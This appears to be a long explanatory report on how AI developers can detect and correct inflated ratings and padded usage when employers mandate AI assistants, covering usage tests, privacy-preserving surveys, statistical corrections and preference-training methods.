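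Repeated prompts can have innocent causes. The claims analyst might type "Summarise this thread" 40 times in a month, each time for a different thread. To tell whether she was repeating the same request, the developer would have to compare the attached emails as well as the words she typed.

Finding off-task queries takes a classifier, a program that sorts them into categories, and people have to check its labels. Simple agreement can mislead here. If 90 percent of queries are about work, a classifier that calls everything work will agree with people 90 percent of the time and never find any padding. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

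κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The useless classifier scores zero because its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 90 percent. The three people who checked Gong and colleagues' classifier scored 0.872 against each other on a version of kappa for several people. The classifier scored 0.815, so it was almost as consistent as they were.

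That agreement shows the classifier labels queries roughly as people would, but people can't always recognise padding either. Under Gong and colleagues' instructions, even a single term from the employee's field counts as clearly work-related, so a salesperson could type nothing but product names and the classifier would label it as work. It also classified each message without the rest of the conversation, which makes short follow-ups hard to label correctly.

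The style of queries may also be a sign of pressure. When MedTech Corp's quota fell, employees wrote clearer prompts. They sent about 31 fewer requests a month for information or advice, and about 3 more requests to write, change or calculate something. If a customer's staff mostly send vague questions, they may be filling a quota, but they may also be beginners, since a mandate brings in many new users.

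### What happens when a quota is lifted

Bunching, timing and content tests all compare usage with an assumed normal pattern. When a quota changes, the developer can make a better comparison by looking at the same people before and after the change. For this, the developer needs to know when the rule changed, whom the change covered and who remained under the old rule.

The calculation is the difference-in-differences that Gong and colleagues applied to query counts, and a developer could use it on ratings too. Imagine that two offices of the same firm must use an assistant and that both give thumbs-ups to 85 percent of its answers. One office drops the requirement, and its approval falls to 70 percent. Approval in the other office falls to 82 percent over the same period, because the developer has released a slightly worse update. The estimated effect of dropping the requirement is:

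(70 − 85) − (82 − 85) = −12 points

A fall in use and ratings after an office makes the assistant optional is stronger evidence of pressure than repeated prompts or month-end spikes, because most innocent explanations apply equally before and after the change. Someone who reuses a prompt or writes reports at the end of the month will probably keep doing so, and a sincere enthusiast has no reason to rate the assistant lower because it is now optional. If a model update reaches this office and one that still requires the assistant, subtracting the second office's change from the first's removes the update's effect.

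The comparison can still go wrong if something else changed in only one office. A firm might drop an office's quota in the same month that it trains the staff there, or just as that office's busy season ends. Employees still under the quota might also hear about the change and relax early, which would make the effect look smaller.

Gong and colleagues' result held when they left out the month in which each branch switched, and when they included only employees who stayed at the company throughout. But when they allowed each branch to follow its own trend, the estimated drop in work-related queries that weren't repeats increased from 2.7 to 8.7 a month, and the larger estimate was marginally significant. This slightly weakens the case that the company lost no useful activity by lowering the quota, though repeated and off-task queries still accounted for most of the total drop.

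Ratings are harder than query counts to compare before and after a quota ends, because an employee who stops rating has no score, whereas one who stops using the assistant has a count of zero. Gong and colleagues kept people who stopped using the assistant in their data. If dissatisfied users stop rating as soon as they are free to, approval could rise after the quota ends, and the developer might conclude that there had never been any pressure. The developer should compare people who rated in both periods and separately report how many stopped. No published study appears to have run this test on ratings of an AI assistant.

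### Users who approve of everything

Developers can search each user's rating history for people who never criticise. A user who likes 80 percent of answers and rates honestly has about a 1 in 800 chance (0.8 to the power of 30) of giving 30 thumbs-ups in a row. If the user likes 98 percent, the chance is better than even. To interpret such a run, the developer needs to know how often the user is really satisfied, which is what it was trying to learn from the ratings.

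Nearly perfect ratings are also common where no employer is involved. According to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), almost 95 percent of Airbnb hosts had an average rating between 4.5 and 5 stars. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) found that on a large website where clients hire freelancers, the share of jobs with a five-star rating rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years.

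Psychologists have a similar problem with people who fill in surveys without paying attention. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which they told some participants to answer carelessly, then tested 14 ways of identifying them. Looking for long runs of identical answers was among the worst. It didn't work at all when agreeing with any question on a topic always meant more of whatever was being measured, and the researchers advise against using it. Long runs of thumbs-up ratings may be similarly uninformative, because a thumbs-up always means approval.

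Consistency checks worked much better in those experiments. They rely on an attentive person answering similar questions alike and opposite questions differently. A thumbs-up button doesn't offer such pairs of questions, but a developer could compare how often a user approves correct answers with how often she approves answers that later proved wrong, such as code that failed a test. If the rates are the same, her ratings provide little information. She may be careless, under pressure, or unable to see the faults.

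Careless users differ from pressured ones, though. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) quotes a definition of careless respondents as people who don't base their answers on what the question says. The claims analyst wasn't careless, since she knew what was wrong with the summary she approved. Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, add that even a long run of extreme scores can come from someone who is paying attention. Their method estimates the probability that a person is careless instead of giving a yes or no, but they recommend scales of at least ten questions, preferably with some worded positively and some negatively, and few people would answer that many about an email summary.

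Very strong pressure can defeat any test for unusual raters. *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models sellers who can pay to raise their own ratings. As the reward for a top rating grows, almost every seller displays one. Buyers can learn to distrust the top score, but they can't use it to tell those sellers apart. Similarly, if everyone at a company approves of every answer, a developer can discount the ratings but can't work out from them which answers were good.

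### Approval and what users keep

A better sign of an empty rating may be that it is unrelated to what the user does next. To test this, the developer matches ratings with records of whether people kept the output, then subtracts the share of rejected answers they kept from the share of approved answers they kept. Suppose people at most customers keep 80 percent of approved answers and 30 percent of rejected ones, a gap of 50 points. At one customer, they keep 60 percent and 55 percent, a gap of 5 points. A thumbs-up from that customer is almost no evidence that the answer was useful.

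No study seems to have done this for AI assistants at work, but *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) applies a similar check to drivers' ratings, comparing each driver's current rating with the tone of the next ten reviews. Higher ratings predicted more positive reviews. The platform's later rating systems were also substantially more informative about ride quality than its original two-option system. According to the paper, even good ratings will explain only a modest share of later outcomes, because those outcomes are measured imprecisely. A developer should therefore compare customers with each other instead of expecting a gap of any particular size.

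The gap can be small for reasons other than pressure. Someone who asks for an explanation may learn from it and keep nothing. The developer should compare similar tasks and ignore customers with too few thumbs-downs for a reliable figure. Pressure can also affect both measures at once. The claims analyst approved her summary and copied it, so her rating would look informative unless the developer could see that she had added the deadline by hand.

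### Named and anonymous ratings

A developer could also measure how ratings change when employers can see them. It would randomly assign users to give either a rating visible to their employer or an anonymous one hidden from it, and tell them which. If 84 percent of the visible ratings and 73 percent of the hidden ones are positive, visibility accounts for about 11 points. Random assignment matters because dissatisfied people would probably choose anonymity if given the choice. The developer should also check that response rates are similar in the two groups.

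The closest real evidence comes from a freelancing website. For ten months, clients rated freelancers publicly and also told the website privately whether they would hire them again. The website didn't show the private answers to freelancers or other clients. About 15 percent of clients privately answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 percent publicly gave three stars or less. Of the clients who answered "definitely not", 28.4 percent publicly gave four stars or more.

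The two questions were different, so some of those clients may have been honest both times. But Filippas and colleagues also found that average private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose, which a difference in wording is unlikely to explain. In a survey by the website, 20 percent of clients said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes a test by the website in which private feedback predicted later feedback, both private and public, better than public feedback did.

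The website then began showing the private scores to future clients, combined in batches so that freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores started rising immediately, while the tone of written comments hardly changed. Hiding clients' names was not enough once they knew that a low score could hurt the freelancer. An anonymous rating that counts towards a department's satisfaction rate could have the same weakness. For this test, the developer has to either keep the hidden ratings out of the employer's dashboard altogether or use a survey method that conceals each person's answer.

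Written comments can provide a second measure where no private rating exists. Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from comments written early in the website's history, then applied it to later comments. Actual ratings had risen much more than the model predicted, and the researchers attributed over half of the six-year increase to falling standards. A developer could train a similar model on customers known to have no AI mandate, then look for customers whose thumbs-ups are more positive than their comments. This would require enough users to write comments.

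### What the tests miss

A worker who is sincerely enthusiastic about an AI assistant and one who fears her manager may both use it every day, approve nearly all of its output and keep most of it. Unless the developer can ask them privately, the best way to tell them apart is to see how each behaves when the pressure changes, but many employers will never change it while the developer is collecting data.

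Normal usage doesn't show that the ratings are honest. If a company has no usage quota but a manager reads everyone's feedback, staff would send ordinary queries at ordinary times and still hesitate to click thumbs-down. People may also pad their usage to meet a quota but rate the answers honestly because nobody at work looks at the ratings.

False alarms are another problem, because a developer rarely knows which customers have quotas or how common quotas are. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 customers have a quota, and a test flags 80 of them along with 10 percent of the other 900. Of the 170 customers flagged, 90 have no quota. It would be reasonable to ask all 170 about their policies, but not to discard their ratings.

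### What a developer would need to record

Most of this guesswork would be unnecessary if developers recorded the conditions under which people gave feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that data from paid annotators often includes the time of each judgement but usually not their workload, breaks or time on the task. They suggest looking for sudden shifts in judgements around known events, such as new instructions or a new version of the model. For workplace feedback, the important events are changes in the employer's rules, so a developer could ask each customer:

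- whether it requires, rewards or tracks AI use, and what it counts;
- what the threshold and deadline are, if there are any;
- which teams the rules cover, and when they started, changed or ended;
- whether managers can see individual ratings or have asked staff to give them.

The customer's answers won't always be right. Branches may keep enforcing an old quota after headquarters has lowered it, as some did at MedTech Corp, and a team leader may have a rule that nobody at headquarters knows about. Comparing the answers with spikes in the customer's usage would reveal some of these mistakes.

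These facts describe the employer, so collecting them intrudes little on workers' privacy. The tests can intrude much more. Testing for bunching requires only monthly totals, but the dates and times of queries also show when someone works, and a content test requires the text of their queries. Gong and colleagues linked the full text of employees' queries to personnel records and, for some employees, to their sales. The examples they give for their classifier include a message about lost friendships and past mistakes. Uglanova and colleagues suggest that response times or mouse movements could help identify careless answers, but collecting those from office workers would mean monitoring them even more closely.

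If a developer told a company which employees were padding their usage, the company might punish them, and their colleagues would learn to pad more convincingly. A developer can reduce this risk by reporting results only for large groups and deleting the text after labelling it.

A developer that removes customers' names from ratings, as Anthropic does, could first attach a short label, such as "monthly quota in force". The label would have to be broad enough for many customers to share, since an unusual rule could identify the company on its own.

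## Collecting honest answers and correcting biased data

A developer may be able to tell from usage logs that a company has a quota for AI use, but not what its staff privately think of the AI. To find out, the developer can ask questions in a way that makes honest answers safe, correct the ratings it already has, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Randomized response

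Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that people misreport on a sensitive question only when four conditions all hold. They have someone in mind while answering, they think that person could discover or guess the answer, they think they know which answer that person wants, and they expect to be worse off if they give a different one. The claims analyst meets all four when she rates Copilot. An anonymous survey is meant to remove the second condition, but it works only if she believes that nobody can trace her answer.

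Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects her even if someone does trace it. In one version, each employee privately draws a number from 1 to 10 before saying whether the tool helps. Anyone who draws 1 or 2 has to say that it doesn't, and everyone else answers honestly. If p is the share of staff who honestly think the tool doesn't help, and g is the share of forced answers, then:

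share answering "does not help" = g + (1 − g)p

Here g is 0.2. If 44 percent of the answers are "does not help", p is (0.44 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 30 percent. The researcher can estimate the share of respondents who meant that answer without learning which ones did.

If the analyst's manager saw her negative answer, she could say that she had drawn a 2. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) calls this plausible deniability. The protection is strongest where honest complaints are rare. In this example, about 45 percent of the negative answers are forced, but if only 2 percent of staff honestly disliked the tool, about 93 percent of the negative answers would be forced. The survey needs about 1.8 times as many people to be as precise as a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

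This version protects only employees who criticize the tool. An employee who says the tool helps must have meant it, which could embarrass her in a team that looks down on AI. To protect her too, the researcher would also have to require some respondents to say that the tool helps, whatever they think.

A bigger problem is that the employee draws the number herself. If she fears her manager, she can draw a 2 and still say that the tool helps. If enough people do this, the remaining negative answers are mostly sincere, so anyone who gives one is exposed again.

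### A test in a garment firm

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues solved this problem by having the survey system change the answers, a method they call hard garbling. They tested it with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers.

Interviewers surveyed 2,245 workers from two of the firm's plants by phone, outside working hours. They asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For about half the workers, chosen at random, the system recorded two in every ten answers as "yes" whatever the worker said. The interviewers explained this beforehand, and told workers that anyone who said yes would therefore not be the only one.

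| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it in the standard survey | Increase from garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

After excluding the automatic yeses, reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled. Having interviewers chat about family and hobbies first did not significantly increase reporting, and neither did leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor.

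Garbling depends on people following the procedure exactly. One interviewer entered answers incorrectly, so the researchers had to discard all 101 of that person's surveys. Workers also have to trust whoever runs the system, which is easier if it isn't their employer. The interviewers' script included an assurance that the system made it "safe to report an issue", which Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge might have persuaded some workers who didn't understand how the garbling worked.

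The experiment is good evidence that employees will reveal more in a survey their employer supports if their individual answers can't incriminate them. The effect could be much smaller for opinions of software, because criticising Copilot is less dangerous than accusing a supervisor. Boudreau and colleagues also assume that nobody makes a false accusation. But workers who fear that AI will replace them have a reason to complain falsely about it, and garbling would protect them too.

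Engineers can't tell from a garbled complaint which answer to fix, since the complaint may be automatic. Such complaints are more useful for estimating how many people at a company, or in a type of job, are dissatisfied.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer in a count. A researcher randomly divides employees into two groups and gives the first a list of four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week" and "I ate lunch at my desk yesterday". The second group gets the same list plus "I have praised an AI tool at work that I did not find useful". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second group's is 2.5, the extra statement is true of about 40 percent of employees.

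If an employee says that three of the five statements are true of them, nobody can tell which three, but an answer of five reveals that all are true, including the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person.

List experiments are imprecise because the counts vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the sensitive statement, and only half the sample sees that statement. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 2,000 people, the 40 percent in the example would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement in one of them, roughly halves the variance of the estimate.

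A direct question can therefore be closer to the truth even if some people lie. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is the better choice only if lying would shift the direct answer by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias was usually below 10 points. It was larger where people might overstate their support for an authoritarian government, averaging 14.2 points across 21 studies. Employees' praise for a tool their boss chose probably resembles this case more than most, although a boss has less power than an authoritarian government.

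Keeping answers secret also doesn't help people remember. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 people who take part in paid studies on the website Prolific. When asked directly, 11.3 percent said they had used AI to help complete a study. A list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2 percent, which was not significantly different. The list experiment was less precise than the direct question, even with four times as many respondents.

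The researchers also obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and found that 68 percent had used it on a study. About 63 percent of the people surveyed were weekly users, so if they had behaved like those 408, at least 43 percent of the whole sample should have said yes. The workers who shared their histories may not be typical, but the gap between 43 percent and the survey result is too large to attribute to that with much confidence. Those workers had used ChatGPT on only 1 percent of their submissions, so many of the people surveyed may have forgotten using it or may not have thought that one question to a chatbot counted. A list experiment about false praise could miss forgotten thumbs-ups in the same way.

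### Rewards for honesty

Instead of hiding answers, a researcher can try to reward honest ones. Nobody can check whether a stated opinion is honest, so the reward has to depend on other people's answers.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

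score for an answer = log(actual share / typical predicted share)

Suppose 30 percent of staff say an assistant doesn't help, but the typical prediction was 20 percent. Those people each score log(30/20), or 0.41. If the other 70 percent say it does help and the typical prediction was 80 percent, they each score log(70/80), or −0.13. People can expect to score best by answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A sceptic expects more sceptics than her colleagues do, so she expects her honest answer to be more common than predicted. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

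All this assumes that the other respondents are honest. If everybody praises the assistant and predicts that everybody else will too, everybody scores log(1), which is zero. They give up the bonus they could have earned by being honest, but keep their manager's approval, which may be worth more.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes Prelec's point that the difference between the scores for honest and dishonest answers shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. Both can easily happen in a workplace. A firm may circulate the satisfaction rate from its Copilot dashboard, and some staff may give a thumbs-up because the summary is good while others do so because their manager is watching.

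In peer prediction, each person gives only her own answer and is rewarded according to how well it predicts a randomly chosen peer's answer. If the analyst notices a missing deadline, she has reason to think that a colleague who reads the same summary will dislike it too, so an honest complaint should score well. But *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that the method can't reward honesty unless what she notices is connected to what the colleague reports. If he praises every summary to please their manager, the missing deadline doesn't help her predict his rating.

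Colleagues can also do well by all giving the same answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives the example of reviewers who earn at least as much by rejecting every paper as they would by reviewing honestly. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) proves that honesty stops being stable once the group that can gain by colluding exceeds a certain size. Employees under an AI mandate wouldn't need to collude, because their employer has already told them which answer it prefers.

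*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, and shows that honesty can be approximately the best strategy in a large enough pool of participants, even when they start with different beliefs. This result doesn't address managers who reward employees for praising AI. A developer might do better by scoring each employee's answers against those of people at firms that don't require AI use, but the bonus for a good score would still have to be worth more to the employee than her manager's approval.

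### Working backwards from observed approval

Most developers already have large numbers of ratings and can't collect them again. If they know the pressure rate, q, they can reverse the formula for observed approval:

p = (observed − q) / (1 − q)

The calculation is the same as for randomized response, except that in randomized response the researcher chooses the rate. Suppose observed approval is 76 percent. True approval is then about 66 percent if q is 0.3, 60 percent if q is 0.4, and 52 percent if q is 0.5. A developer that knows only that q is between 0.3 and 0.5 should report a range of 52 to 66 percent. If it releases features with at least 65 percent approval, it can't tell from these ratings whether the feature qualifies.

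The formula assumes that pressure only turns thumbs-downs into thumbs-ups. A more general correction also allows for satisfied users who give a thumbs-down. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it for language models that grade other models' answers. In terms of ratings, it is:

p = (observed − thumbs-up rate among dissatisfied users) / (thumbs-up rate among satisfied users − thumbs-up rate among dissatisfied users)

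If 95 percent of satisfied users and 40 percent of dissatisfied ones give a thumbs-up, an observed approval rate of 76 percent implies that about 65 percent of users are satisfied. If every satisfied user gave a thumbs-up, the same observed rate would imply that 60 percent are satisfied.

The correction becomes less reliable as pressure rises. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the two rates in the denominator are close together. With 1,000 ratings, an observed approval rate of 76 percent has a margin of error of 2.6 points. Even if the developer knows q exactly, the margin for true approval is 5.3 points when q is 0.5 and 8.8 points when q is 0.7.

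To estimate q, the developer needs some honest answers from the same kind of workers about the same kind of output. If a garbled survey puts true approval at 60 percent and the approval rate in ordinary ratings is 76 percent, q is (0.76 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.4. But if the survey has a margin of error of 5 points, q could be from about 0.31 to 0.47. The developer would also need separate estimates for emails, slides and code if workers feel more pressure to praise some kinds of output than others.

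A simpler approach doesn't need q. Suppose 400 workers rate the same answers twice, once in the ordinary way and once privately. They approve of 77 percent in their ordinary ratings and 61 percent in private, so the developer subtracts 16 points from the 76 percent approval in its full data and gets 60 percent. This correction relies on the private ratings being honest and on the 400 workers being typical of the rest. Statisticians call a refined version of this method prediction-powered inference. *ABC-Align* (2026) adapts it to training on preferences, and simulates a source of labels that is consistently biased in one direction.

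Hanada and Futami (2026) report in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that, without honest answers, even a majority vote doesn't generally remove the bias. One rater's share of positive ratings doesn't show whether she is lenient or the answers she rated are good. Hanada and Futami can correct the bias exactly if they know each rater's error rates. A developer that garbles ratings on purpose knows how often it changed them, so this noise is easier to remove than the noise from workplace pressure.

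### Weighting towards voluntary users

A developer could give more weight to ratings from people who use AI by choice, but it would first have to adjust for their jobs. Suppose engineers give 80 percent of the voluntary ratings and approve 80 percent of answers, while claims staff give the other 20 percent and approve half. The average approval rate is 74 percent. If claims staff make up 80 percent of the people with access to the tool, the developer should make their ratings count for 80 percent of the average, which lowers it to 56 percent.

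Replacing pressured ratings with voluntary ones works only if voluntary users have the same opinion of the tool as colleagues in the same job who wouldn't have chosen it. They probably don't, since people choose tools they like. In the earlier example of a firm that made an assistant compulsory, this replacement would have increased the error from 20 points to 30.

Weighting is safer when people use or avoid the tool for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as their firm having bought licences for only some offices. The developer must also make sure that supposedly voluntary use is in fact voluntary. No published study appears to have tested this kind of weighting on ratings from workers who must use AI.

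### When raters agree for the wrong reason

Another option is to estimate how reliable each rater is. The standard method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, needs several people to judge each answer. It starts with a guess at the correct verdicts, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each rater is right when the correct verdict is positive and when it is negative, uses those rates to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

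Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this method to choices between two answers. They then give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree, so a unanimous verdict counts for more than a 3–2 split. They report better results than standard training on several benchmarks.

The Dawid-Skene method can correct for a reviewer who approves everything, because that reviewer's verdicts are the same for good and bad answers. It is less reliable when pressure makes many reviewers favour the same kind of answer. Suppose three claims analysts approve smooth summaries because their managers read them, while a fourth checks the deadlines. Because the first three agree on every summary, the method would probably rate them as accurate and the fourth as unreliable. Training a model on their shared verdicts would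 then reinforce the mistake.

The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that methods with this assumption can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when raters share a lasting bias. Suppose a label starts with even odds of being right, and independent reviewers approve 80 percent of right labels and 20 percent of wrong ones. Three approvals raise the odds to 64 to 1. But if a shared bias makes reviewers approve 80 percent of both, three approvals leave the odds even.

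*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports the same problem with language models that judged whether claims were true. The researchers used the Dawid-Skene method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models could agree on false claims. Some of the estimates were lower than the measured rate of false agreement, because the method can count a shared error as evidence of correctness.

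Yang and colleagues' system tracks two possible explanations for reviewers' agreement together, that the label is right and that the reviewers share a bias. It can ask for a fresh label or send the case to someone for a final decision instead of collecting more approvals. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced the combined penalty for errors and checking by an average of 4.65 percent compared with tracking the two possibilities separately. The gain is modest, and the system needs to know how the biases affect reviewers, so a developer would have to measure the pressure on employees before using it for workplace ratings.

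The developer can also choose raters who are less likely to share a bias. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes dividing related sources into at least three groups so that any shared errors stay within a group. The groups could be a firm's employees, outside annotators and automatic checks against the original emails. Three firms that all require AI use would be a worse choice, because their employees could be under similar pressure.

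Testing raters for consistency won't remove the bias that workplace pressure causes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to people whose choices change with time, wording or the order of the answers. This should reduce the influence of careless raters, but an employee who always chooses what her manager would like will pass these tests.

### Training on unreliable preferences

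Some training methods expect a share of the labels to be wrong. Many are variants of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO treats every recorded choice as correct. Robust DPO assumes that a known share of choices, ε, point the wrong way, and adjusts the loss, which measures how badly the model fits a choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

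corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the recorded choice − ε × loss on the reversed choice] / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is 0.5, the denominator is zero and the choices contain no information. At lower values, the correction works well for random mistakes. For example, if people honestly prefer answer A 70 percent of the time and a fifth of the choices are reversed at random (ε = 0.2), A wins 62 percent of the time. The correction restores the 70 percent.

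Workplace pressure pushes choices in one direction, but robust DPO corrects for choices reversed at random. Suppose people honestly prefer A 60 percent of the time, but pressure sends a fifth of all choices to B regardless of quality, so A wins only 48 percent. Robust DPO with ε set to 0.2 would adjust A's share to about 47 percent, which is further from the truth, because it treats the push towards B as a real preference for B that random mistakes have weakened.

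*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each choice its own weight. A weight of 1 keeps the choice as recorded, 0.5 removes its influence, and 0 reverses it. The method starts with ordinary DPO, lowers the weight of choices that strongly contradict the resulting model, and trains again. When the researchers reversed 10 to 30 percent of the choices before fine-tuning a language model, its performance did not fall as that share rose. It even did better than ordinary DPO on the original choices, perhaps because those contained mistakes too.

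The method needs most choices to be reliable and the first model to have learned roughly the right preferences. If pressure has already biased that model towards smooth but incomplete summaries, the choices that contradict it will be the honest ones, and the method may reverse them. A single choice also gives limited evidence of whether it was honest. Honest people would often split about 65 to 35 between two decent summaries. With that split, if a recorded choice is as likely as not to be the reverse of the honest one, even a perfect model of honest preferences will be wrong at least 35 percent of the time about whether it was reversed.

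A more promising approach models the bias directly. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a term for each feature that might sway annotators, such as an answer's length, so that training can separate that feature's effect from the rest of the preference. The researchers tested it on data to which they had added a known bias and on MultiPref, a public dataset with about 30,000 judgments from 227 annotators. Models trained with ordinary DPO learned the shared bias in every test, and BA-DPO removed most of it.

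To correct workplace ratings this way, a developer has to know which feature the pressure leads people to favor. It also has to estimate how much of that preference is sincere, since some users do want polished text. It could do this by comparing choices from people doing the same tasks at firms with and without AI mandates.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on opinions

A developer or employer can avoid many of these problems by measuring what people do and produce. One way is to give access at random. Suppose an insurer has 200 claims handlers and gives an assistant to 100 of them by lottery. After two months, those with the assistant correctly settle an average of 24 claims a week, and the others settle 22. The estimated effect of access is two claims a week, and this estimate doesn't depend on the handlers' opinions of the assistant. If only 60 percent of the first group used it, the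 estimated effect on those who did is about 3.3 claims a week (2 ÷ 0.6), provided that access made no difference to the other 40 percent.

This works only if staff keep to the lottery's assignments. Those without a licence might use a personal account or ask a colleague for help, which would make the assistant look less useful. METR found a different problem in its second trial, where developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. An employer can limit both problems by assigning licences to whole teams and counting all of each team's work, including tasks that people would rather not have submitted.

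A developer can also randomly assign different versions of a model to offices and compare the accuracy of the finished work. This shows whether the new version is better than the old one, which is what the developer most needs to know before a release.

A cheaper option is for an employer to suspend its AI requirement for a month in one randomly chosen set of teams, then in another, and record who keeps using the tool and for what. Pointless queries dropped when MedTech Corp lowered its quota, which suggests that such a trial could be informative. The employer must convince staff that it won't hold the month's figures against them, and the month should include their usual range of work. Even then, some people may keep using a mediocre tool out of habit, or stop using a good one because they need a break from learning it.

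Economists sometimes measure how much people value something by asking what payment they would accept to give it up. An employee names the smallest payment for which she would go without the AI assistant for a month, and the researcher then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she receives that amount and loses access. Otherwise she keeps the assistant and gets nothing. Her best answer is what the access is actually worth to her. Suppose that is £20. If she says £40 to seem keen and the offer is £30, she misses a £10 gain. If she says £10 and the offer is £15, she gives up something worth £20 for £15.

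Asking employees how much money they would accept to give up an AI assistant is an unreliable measure of its usefulness when they are required to use it. An employee who finds the assistant useless might still demand £500 if giving it up would make her miss her quota and lose a promotion. The employer therefore has to exempt from the mandate anyone who gives up access, and keep the figures from managers. Even then, the figure measures the tool's value to her, which may differ from its value to the firm. For example, she might want to keep an assistant that spares her some dull work but introduces mistakes her colleagues have to fix.

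Most participants in the UK government's Copilot trial said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it, but offering them real money to give it up would have shown how much they valued it.

Where someone can define good work, measured outcomes are the most direct evidence of it. For example, a reviewer can count the deadlines missing from a set of summaries without knowing which ones came from Copilot. For software, *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) recommends measures such as the cost per accepted change and how much code people have to rework. Conaway writes for DORA, a research programme that studies software teams, and gives the example of Starburst, a data company that ignores token counts and looks at how fast its developers deliver and how long they take to resolve incidents.

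Outcomes can become targets as well. Conaway also praises Salesforce for counting "Agentic Work Units", or tasks that AI completes. This count is a closer measure of useful work than token use is, but an employee could still inflate it by giving an agent tasks that nobody needed. Inflating the results is harder when the employer combines several outcomes, including some that get worse when people rush. Outcome measures also miss benefits such as less tiring work, so the employer still has to ask employees about those.

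### Removing the incentive

All the corrections so far try to recover opinions that employers have given people a reason to hide. It would be better for employers to remove that reason by no longer scoring individuals on AI use, keeping managers from seeing employees' ratings of the tool, and telling staff clearly that a bad review won't count against them. Conaway argues that individual scores are harmful and suggests that companies consider measuring token use by team, application or type of task instead.

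The employer would lose some of the pressure that gets people to try AI. Conaway accepts that leaderboards can encourage hesitant developers to experiment, and MedTech Corp's quota increased first-time use. But a firm could require each employee to try the assistant on five real tasks, with training, and then let them stop. That would bring in new users without giving them a reason to send pointless queries every month.

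The firm could also reward people for finding faults, but it should reward only faults that someone else can confirm, because a bonus for any complaint would create the opposite bias. With that rule, the analyst would gain more from reporting the missing deadline than from clicking thumbs-up.

Developers can't make employers do any of this, but they could change their own products to hide individual ratings from administrators by default and leave satisfaction rates for small teams off employers' dashboards. They could also stop presenting actions per user as a sign that staff rely on a tool. These changes might cost them some sales to employers who want to monitor staff closely.

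Removing the incentive should improve new feedback, though perhaps slowly, since some of Meta's employees still felt pressure after the company changed its rules. It doesn't correct ratings that a developer has already collected. The most reliable way to correct those is to get honest answers from a small sample of the same workers and use them to estimate the bias. Most methods that don't need such a sample assume that errors are independent or random, and shared pressure makes that assumption false.

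| Remedy | Main cost | Assumption | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | Larger sample | Respondents follow the instructions | Researcher, developer |
| Hard garbling | Larger sample, strict procedure | Respondents trust whoever runs the survey | Independent researcher |
| List experiment | About 14 times the sample of a direct question | Respondents count honestly and remember | Researcher, developer |
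| Truth serum or peer prediction | Payments, complicated rules | Others answer honestly, and the bonus outweighs the employer's rewards | Researcher, developer |
| Reversing the thumbs formula | Low once q is known | q is accurate for each kind of output | Developer |
| Subtracting the bias found in a small private sample | Private ratings from some workers | The sample is honest and typical | Developer |
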